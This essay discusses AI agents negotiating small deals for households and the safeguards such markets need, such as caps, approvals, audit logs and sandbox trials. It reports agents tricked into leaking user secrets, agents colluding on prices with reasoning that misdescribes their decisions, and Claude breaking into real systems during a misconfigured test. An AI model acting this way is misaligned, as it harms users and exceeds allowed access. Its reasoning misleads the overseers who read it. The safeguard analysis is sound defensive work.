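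Agents can also leak secrets. In July 2026 the software developer Simon Willison blogged about a researcher who had tricked Claude into revealing private facts about its user. If the factory learns that the resident would accept 60, it can offer her 61 instead of 80, and she loses 19. The deal still goes through, and leaks might prevent some failed negotiations. But people who expect leaks will stop telling their agents the truth, and the agents will negotiate with the wrong numbers.

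### The same mistake everywhere

Anthropic found that agents built on the same model often make the same choice even when they have thousands of options. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project the same name. In a repeated game where agents could gain by cooperating, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward.

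Such habits could cause trouble on the road. Suppose 200 delivery trucks use the same model, and the households on one street lower their fee by a penny at eight in the morning. All 200 agents might book that street within a second. The households had set their price for an occasional truck, so the harm to them would far exceed the fees. This is a prediction, but the remedy is simple. The households can limit the number of passes sold per hour or raise the fee with each booking, and software can do either automatically.

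A shared error of judgement is harder to correct. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which property to buy. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and the decisive facts were scattered among them. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of other models did so only 17–36% of the time. In a coalition of residents, one agent might know that a nursery is about to open beside the factory. If it doesn't press the point, the coalition could sell its consent at a price that ignores the harm to the children.

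Using several models would reduce both problems and, if they differ enough, make collusion harder. But most households will probably choose the agent with the best reviews. A city that provides public agents could buy them from several suppliers, and a coalition could ask a second model for reasons why the coalition's price is too low.

### What the safeguards cost

Some safeguards require money or time for every deal, while others only need to be set up once. This difference matters a lot when a deal is worth a few pence.

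| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can get past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on spending and selling | Large losses from one bad agent | Many small losses | A few minutes of setup |
| Human approval | Deals the person would reject | Deals approved without reading | Time on every deal |
| Audit logs | Repeated unauthorised actions | Silent price-matching | Computing power and privacy |
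| Identity checks | Fake households and impostors | Real people who lend out their names | A check on joining |
| Fees per request | Flooding | Anyone with enough to gain | Money on every request |
| Separated test markets | Failures that show up in trials | Failures that need real money or people | Delay before launch |

Requiring people to approve each offer brings transaction costs back most directly. If a resident's time is worth £12 an hour, spending 30 seconds on an offer costs her 10p, twice the 5p she would receive for letting a truck through. Across forty households, approval would cost £4, more than the £3 detour. Bichler and colleagues mention sellers' agents that prepare price changes for a person to approve. This makes sense for a shop because one decision can cover hundreds of sales. A household could also approve a month's rules at once, such as no more than five trucks a day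 and none after eight in the evening. It should still read a twenty-year contract with a factory before its agent signs.

Limits take less effort but need some care. A rule that the agent must ask before any deal above £20 won't stop it from making a hundred deals at £19, so the household also needs a cap on the weekly total. Because a resident mostly sells rights instead of buying things, a spending cap does little to protect her. She needs a cap on how many hours of quiet her agent can sell.

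Software can do most of the log checking. After finding the fourth of its four security incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this search flagged. The review found no further cases of similar severity. An earlier and much smaller scan had missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts, so an audit also depends on complete records. A market's logs would also contain the lowest price each household would accept, which would give people a reason to steal them.

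Checking agents' logs is a poor defence against collusion. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) studied the written reasoning of nine language models that set prices. The model whose reasoning best matched how it made decisions still kept prices above the competitive level. The most collusive model's reasoning included an explicit intention to cooperate, but misdescribed how the model reached its prices. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm consumers however the agents arrive at them. A regulator could compare fees on similar streets and investigate where they stay high, without deciding what any agent intended.

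Identity checks matter wherever each household receives a payment. If fifty trucks a day pay 5p per household, a fraudster who invents ten households would collect £25 a day. A check that costs £5 per household would take the fees from a hundred trucks to recover. That would take two days on this street, but several years on a street with one truck a fortnight. Shahidi and colleagues discuss stronger systems, such as iris scans that show each person is unique, but few families would want to have their eyes scanned for such small payments. The council's existing list of addresses may be enough.

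Krier, Tomašev and others recommend testing whole markets in "sandbox economies" before they can do much harm. These would be fully or partly sealed off from the real economy and would include audits and reputation systems, according to the paper's abstract, which is reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier, continued*. A fully sealed market could show whether a particular set of agents fixes prices or floods a street with trucks, but not what real families would accept. The next step might therefore be a trial on a single street with real money and a limit of £5 a week per household. The operators would also have to check that the seal holds. In Anthropic's four security incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test had been set up incorrectly and the systems it broke into were real.
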